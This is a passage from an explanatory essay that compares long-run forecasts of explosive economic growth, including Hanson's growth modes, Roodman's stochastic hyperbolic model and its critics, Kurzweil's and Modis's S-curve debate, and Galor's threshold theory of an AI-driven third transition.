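| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The two versions fit almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 per cent, but they describe the present differently. In the three-mode version, which Hanson prefers, the world was still midway through a long switch to industry in 2000, so output was doubling more slowly than it eventually would.

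Hanson forecasts the speed of the next mode by assuming that it will outpace industry by as much as an earlier mode outpaced the one before it. In the three-mode version, farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these numbers gives doubling times of 1.3 and 2.3 weeks for the next mode. An economy that doubled every two weeks would become about 67 million times larger in a year.

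One way to estimate when the industrial era will end is to assume that it will last for as many of its own doubling times as an earlier mode did. Farming lasted for about seven and a half. At 6.3 years each, the same number starting in 2020 would take 47 years and end in 2067. Foraging lasted for slightly more doubling times, which gives 2075. Hanson also tried comparing how much total output grew under each mode, and added the evolution of animal brains as another precedent. The largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, roughly sixteen times in all.

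The table shows how the forecast changes with the list of modes and their dates. The row that moves industry to 2060 is a recalculation that uses the date Hanson's method gives if the data stop in 1900.

| Assumption | Next doubling time | Next transition |
|---|---|---|
| Three modes, counting each mode's own doublings | 1.3 or 2.3 weeks | 2067 or 2075 |
| Three modes, counting growth in total output | 1.3 or 2.3 weeks | 1976 or 1996 |
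| Three modes, with brain growth as the only precedent | 2.1 weeks | 2072 or 2120 |
| Three modes, with industry dominant from 2060 | 1.3 or 2.3 weeks | About 2108 or 2116 |
| Four modes, counting growth in total output | 3 weeks, 1 year or 4 years | 1963, 2032 or 2066 |

Dropping brain growth hardly changes the forecast speed of growth, but it removes the latest dates. Adding the unnamed mode changes the speed far more, because it splits the jump from farming to industry into two smaller ones. Hanson found this mode hard to interpret and suspected it was there only to smooth the curve. With it included, the slowest forecast has output doubling every four years instead of every 2.3 weeks. Even that is growth of 19 per cent a year, so every version predicts far faster growth than any of the forecasts based on electricity or computers.

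The headline figure also changed as Hanson revised the work. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message Hanson posted in June 1998, gave a range of one month to four years. The May 2000 version of the paper gives a doubling time measured in weeks, and the abstract of the final version gives one measured in days.

Hanson checked the method by fitting it to data up to 1900. The four-mode version predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the three-mode version predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. This is a good result for the four-mode version, but it tests whether the method can follow a mode that has already begun, which is easier than predicting a new one.

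A harder test is to imagine a forecaster in 1700 who knew only about foraging and farming. Assuming that farming would last for as many doublings as foraging, they would have predicted the next growth mode around the year 3240, with a doubling time of 3.7 years. The doubling time is not far off, but the date is more than a thousand years late. Hanson likewise concluded that the method's timing is less reliable than its growth rates, which limits its use for forecasting when AI will transform the economy.

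### Growth that rises with the size of the economy

The alternative to modes is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger:

*dy/dt = a·y^(1+b)*

Here y is output, dy/dt is how much it grows each year, and a and b are constants. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, a·y^b. If b is zero, the rate never changes and growth is exponential. If b is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

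Suppose b is 1 and the economy has just begun a doubling that will take 100 years. The next takes 50 years, the one after that 25, and so on. All the doublings together take 200 years, and there are infinitely many of them, so output becomes infinite on a definite date. With b at 0.55 the doublings take 100, 68 and 47 years, and the total is about 315. In general:

*years until output becomes infinite = 1 / (b × current growth rate)*

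If b is 0.55, the equation implies that an economy growing by 3 per cent a year will reach infinite output in about 61 years. Output cannot be infinite, so the equation must stop working by then.

Economists have a reason to expect growth to accelerate. Everyone can use the same idea at once, and a larger economy can support more people who look for new ones. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) gives an example that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, producing one unit of output. If investment doubles the first three, output doubles. If it doubles technology too, output quadruples. There is then four times as much to invest, which raises each input from two units to six and output to 36. Standard growth models avoid this outcome by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy spends on research.

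In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates and calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and fell by half over the next fifty years. Hanson fitted a hyperbola to world output for comparison with the growth modes, and it reached infinity in 2004. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the date at 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and the economy.

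### Roodman's model

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, made the most careful attempt in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). He added random shocks to the hyperbolic equation. A shock such as a plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy, which changes its growth rate, so a single shock can shift the later course of history. Output explodes by 3000 BCE in one simulated history and still has not exploded by 5000 CE in others.

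The data start in 10,000 BCE, when four million people lived on $400 a year each, and end in 2019. Over that period, world output rose from $1.6 billion to $73.6 trillion in 1990 prices. Roodman estimated b at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In simulations starting from 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of the futures. The 95 per cent range is sixteen years either side of that median, but this range is valid only if the model has the right form. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model gives an even chance that world output will be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2043.

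Roodman repeated the estimate with other data, and the choice of sample matters a good deal.

| Data | b | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, one figure a decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Output from 1 million BCE to 2019, one figure a decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Output from 1 million BCE to 2019, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Output from 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
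| Output from 10,000 BCE to 2000, older estimates by Brad De Long | 0.52 | 2022 |
| Population from 10,000 BCE to 2019 | About 0.5 | 2175 |

Starting the series almost a million years earlier moves the date by only six years. But it changes what the model implies about the past, because in a simulation that begins in 1 million BCE, the economy has a 98 per cent chance of never taking off. Roodman prefers to start in 10,000 BCE, partly because language had evolved by then and people could pass on ideas much as they do now.

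The end of the series matters more. The median date for the explosion was 31 years away with data up to 2000, and still 28 years away with data up to 2019.

Growth since the middle of the twentieth century has been slower than the model predicts. Roodman's curve to 2047 implies growth of about 6.4 per cent a year in 2019, whereas actual growth since 2000 had averaged 3.7 per cent. The model does not account for this gap because its forecasts depend on the size of the economy in 2019, not on its growth rate. Putting the actual rate into the simple formula, with b still at 0.55, moves the date from 2047 to about 2069.

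Roodman found the same problem when he refit the model at each date using only earlier data. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, and output since 1960 was low relative to them. A good model's errors would have been scattered at random. Other researchers get a better fit by ending the fitted period earlier. *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (2017) fits a single hyperbola to the years from 1000 to 1955 and treats growth since then as following a slower path. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) ends its data in 1973. Growth accelerates in the data before 1973 but not in the data since.

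Whether the slowdown is temporary or permanent depends on its cause, which is most likely that people began having fewer children as they got richer. A commenter on a forum version of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* pointed out that the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model of population also fitted a very long record, then stopped working for this reason. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that this change makes it unsurprising that growth has not sped up since 1880, because if new ideas get harder to find, a growing population of researchers is needed just to keep growth steady.

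Under the same theory, growth could accelerate again if extra output could once again produce extra researchers. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that limits set by human biology might not apply where machines can replace human labour. If a company could turn profits into more AI researchers, the feedback would return, and would probably work much faster than it did through births. This seems the best argument for taking hyperbolic growth seriously, but it depends on what AI will be able to do, which can't be inferred from world output in 5000 BCE.

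Roodman does not expect infinite output, and takes the result as a sign that the economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest. In one simulation, explosive growth uses up natural resources, and output then collapses.

### One break or a continuous acceleration

Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity* disputes the evidence for continuous acceleration. One objection is that the ancient figures are too poor to use. Roodman relies on population estimates by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who were fairly frank about this: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

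A modest error in the population estimate for the year 1 is enough to reverse the trend in growth. Suppose there were 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 450 million in 1500. If there were 200 million in the year 1, population doubled about every 1,800 years before that date and every 1,300 years after it, so growth sped up. If there were 300 million, the figure Johansen and Sornette use, population doubled about every 1,600 years before that date and every 2,600 years after it, so growth slowed down.

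Roodman had tested the effect of bad data by raising all the older figures, by up to a factor of 2.7 for the oldest, and then lowering them by the same factors. The median date moved only to 2043 and 2050. But this test shifts neighbouring figures in the same direction, so the growth between them changes little. It does not cover the case in the previous paragraph, where one figure is wrong and those on either side are right.

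Garfinkel also objected that growth may have changed in a few separate episodes. Of these, only the Industrial Revolution has good records, and it could have been a single break with no acceleration leading up to it. He thought Hanson's three modes were the neatest alternative to a hyperbola, but considered it more likely that growth in each era followed no clear pattern and stayed below some rough ceiling. Radiocarbon studies he collected suggest that farming sped up growth separately in different regions. If so, a smooth world total could hide a series of regional jumps, much as industry averages hid the early gains of factories near hydropower.

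Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in proportion to output (b = 1). In the discussion of the paper, Roodman replied that any b above zero leads to an explosion, so rejecting a b of 1 does not rule one out. He also complained that people were judging which curve fitted best without saying how large or how regular the errors should be, and that without this almost any curve can be made to fit. Another participant argued that a model with three modes has more adjustable parameters, so forecasters should give any particular version of it less initial credence.

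Roodman partly conceded the main point. He already thought growth might well accelerate in episodes, because of the poor fit in the nineteenth century, and he put significant weight on the possibility that all of the episodes are over. He added that an episodic history can still point to an explosion. If Hanson's next mode doubled output in days or weeks, the one after it could arrive within days and double output in seconds, and output in such a series would go to infinity, as it does on the hyperbola.

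Garfinkel seems right that the data before 1500 cannot distinguish a slow acceleration from a flat line with noise. The evidence that English productivity began to rise around 1600 suggests some build-up before the factories, but it comes from one country. Roodman is right that none of this makes another acceleration unlikely, but it does leave forecasters without a date for one. The hyperbola's date depends on b, and the growth modes' date depends on the lengths of earlier eras. Neither b nor those lengths can be estimated from a single well-recorded break.

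### Milestones and S-curves

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works at Google, extends the record much further back than Hanson or Roodman. He plots milestones from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, through life and brains, to human technology. The gaps between milestones shrink, and he extends the pattern to a "singularity" in the mid-2040s, when he expects human and artificial intelligence to merge. He accepts that any one technology improves quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but he argues that because each technology builds on the last, the sequence of curves adds up to exponential progress. Fisher and Severini trace this idea in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a study of the historical assumptions behind AI forecasts.

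A list of milestones is easier to skew than a data series on economic output, because someone has to choose the milestones. People can also name far more inventions from the last century than from the tenth millennium BCE, so the gaps between listed milestones would tend to shrink even if the pace of invention had been constant.

A much shorter list shows how sensitive the result is to the choice of dates. In 1947 François Meyer picked four dates at which human development turned upwards: 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 and 1750. Each gap is about 40 per cent as long as the one before, which puts the next upturn around 2014. Dropping 1100 from the list moves the next upturn to around 3090, while dropping 550 BCE instead moves it to about 1825.

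Theodore Modis, who supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one large S-curve for endless exponential growth. Modis argues that anything subject to competition eventually meets a limit. In the usual equation for an S-curve:

*growth rate = r × (1 − y/K)*

K is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate at levels far below it. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, growth is 99 per cent as fast as it would be with no ceiling, and at 10 per cent it is 90 per cent as fast. Rough historical data could not reveal such a small difference. Kurzweil has replied that the two of them disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off.

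That disagreement can be smaller than it sounds. If computing power doubles every two years and has reached 1 per cent of its ceiling, it will get halfway to the ceiling in about 13 years. If the ceiling is a thousand times higher, getting halfway takes only about 20 years longer, because a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. Two forecasters could therefore agree about the next decade but have very different views of where technology will end up.

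One of Modis's own forecasts shows how S-curves can mislead. In 2005 he fitted one to internet adoption and expected use to level off at about 72 per cent, though he described the forecast as notional. Fisher and Severini put American use at around 92 per cent and still rising. Internet adoption should have been an easy case because a percentage cannot go above 100, whereas nobody knows the ceiling for technology as a whole, or whether it has one.

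Fisher and Severini conclude that much of the argument about transformative AI comes from assumptions like these and not from knowledge of AI. One question they single out is which time frame suits a technological forecast. Kurzweil's begins with the origin of the universe, and on that scale a century of steady growth is too short to notice. Daron Acemoglu forecasts only ten years ahead because he distrusts anything longer, so current obstacles count for much more. The philosopher Margaret Boden objects to making long-range predictions about AI at all. None of them got the time frame from the data, and each choice does much to determine the conclusion.

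Fisher and Severini think science cannot prove any of these answers right. That may be too pessimistic, because some long-range forecasts give dates that can be checked. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal production, and he later predicted that progress would become infinite by 2025. That prediction failed, as did von Foerster's Friday and the 2004 date from Hanson's hyperbola. These failures do not rule out a later explosion, but they are a good reason to distrust the predicted dates.

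### Galor's third transition

The economist Oded Galor has proposed a theory of a coming acceleration that does not depend on fitting a curve to past growth. In *The Third Great Transition*, a working paper from November, Galor (2026) argues that AI would bring a third transition, after the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution.

Galor offers a theory of why advances in AI have not yet sped up productivity growth. In it, AI becomes harder to improve as it gets ahead of the general state of technology, so the two end up growing at the same rate. Productivity growth stays steady and the economy looks stable, but AI's absolute ability keeps rising. Once that ability crosses a threshold, AI can innovate without people and improves itself. The economy then moves either to a much higher steady growth rate or to permanently accelerating growth.

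The threshold mechanism would work in the same way if the number of earlier transitions were one, three or none rather than two. Galor (2025) emphasises one, from stagnation to sustained growth over the past two centuries. Hanson counts three if the change from brain evolution to foraging is included. *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* counts none, since it denies that the Industrial Revolution altered the path of growth and criticises Galor's earlier work for saying that it did. Unlike Hanson, Galor does not need the gap between the first two transitions to predict a third, and the number in the title mainly conveys how large the change would be.

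Galor's theory depends on whether the threshold exists and how far away it is, and productivity statistics are little help with either. Suppose AI's ability grows by 2 per cent a year and the threshold is at 100. If AI is at 50 today, it will reach the threshold in 35 years, and if it is at 80, in about 11. Productivity growth would look the same in both cases until then, and also if there were no threshold, so a long run of steady growth is not evidence for or against the theory. Measurements of how much research AI can complete without human help would be far more informative.
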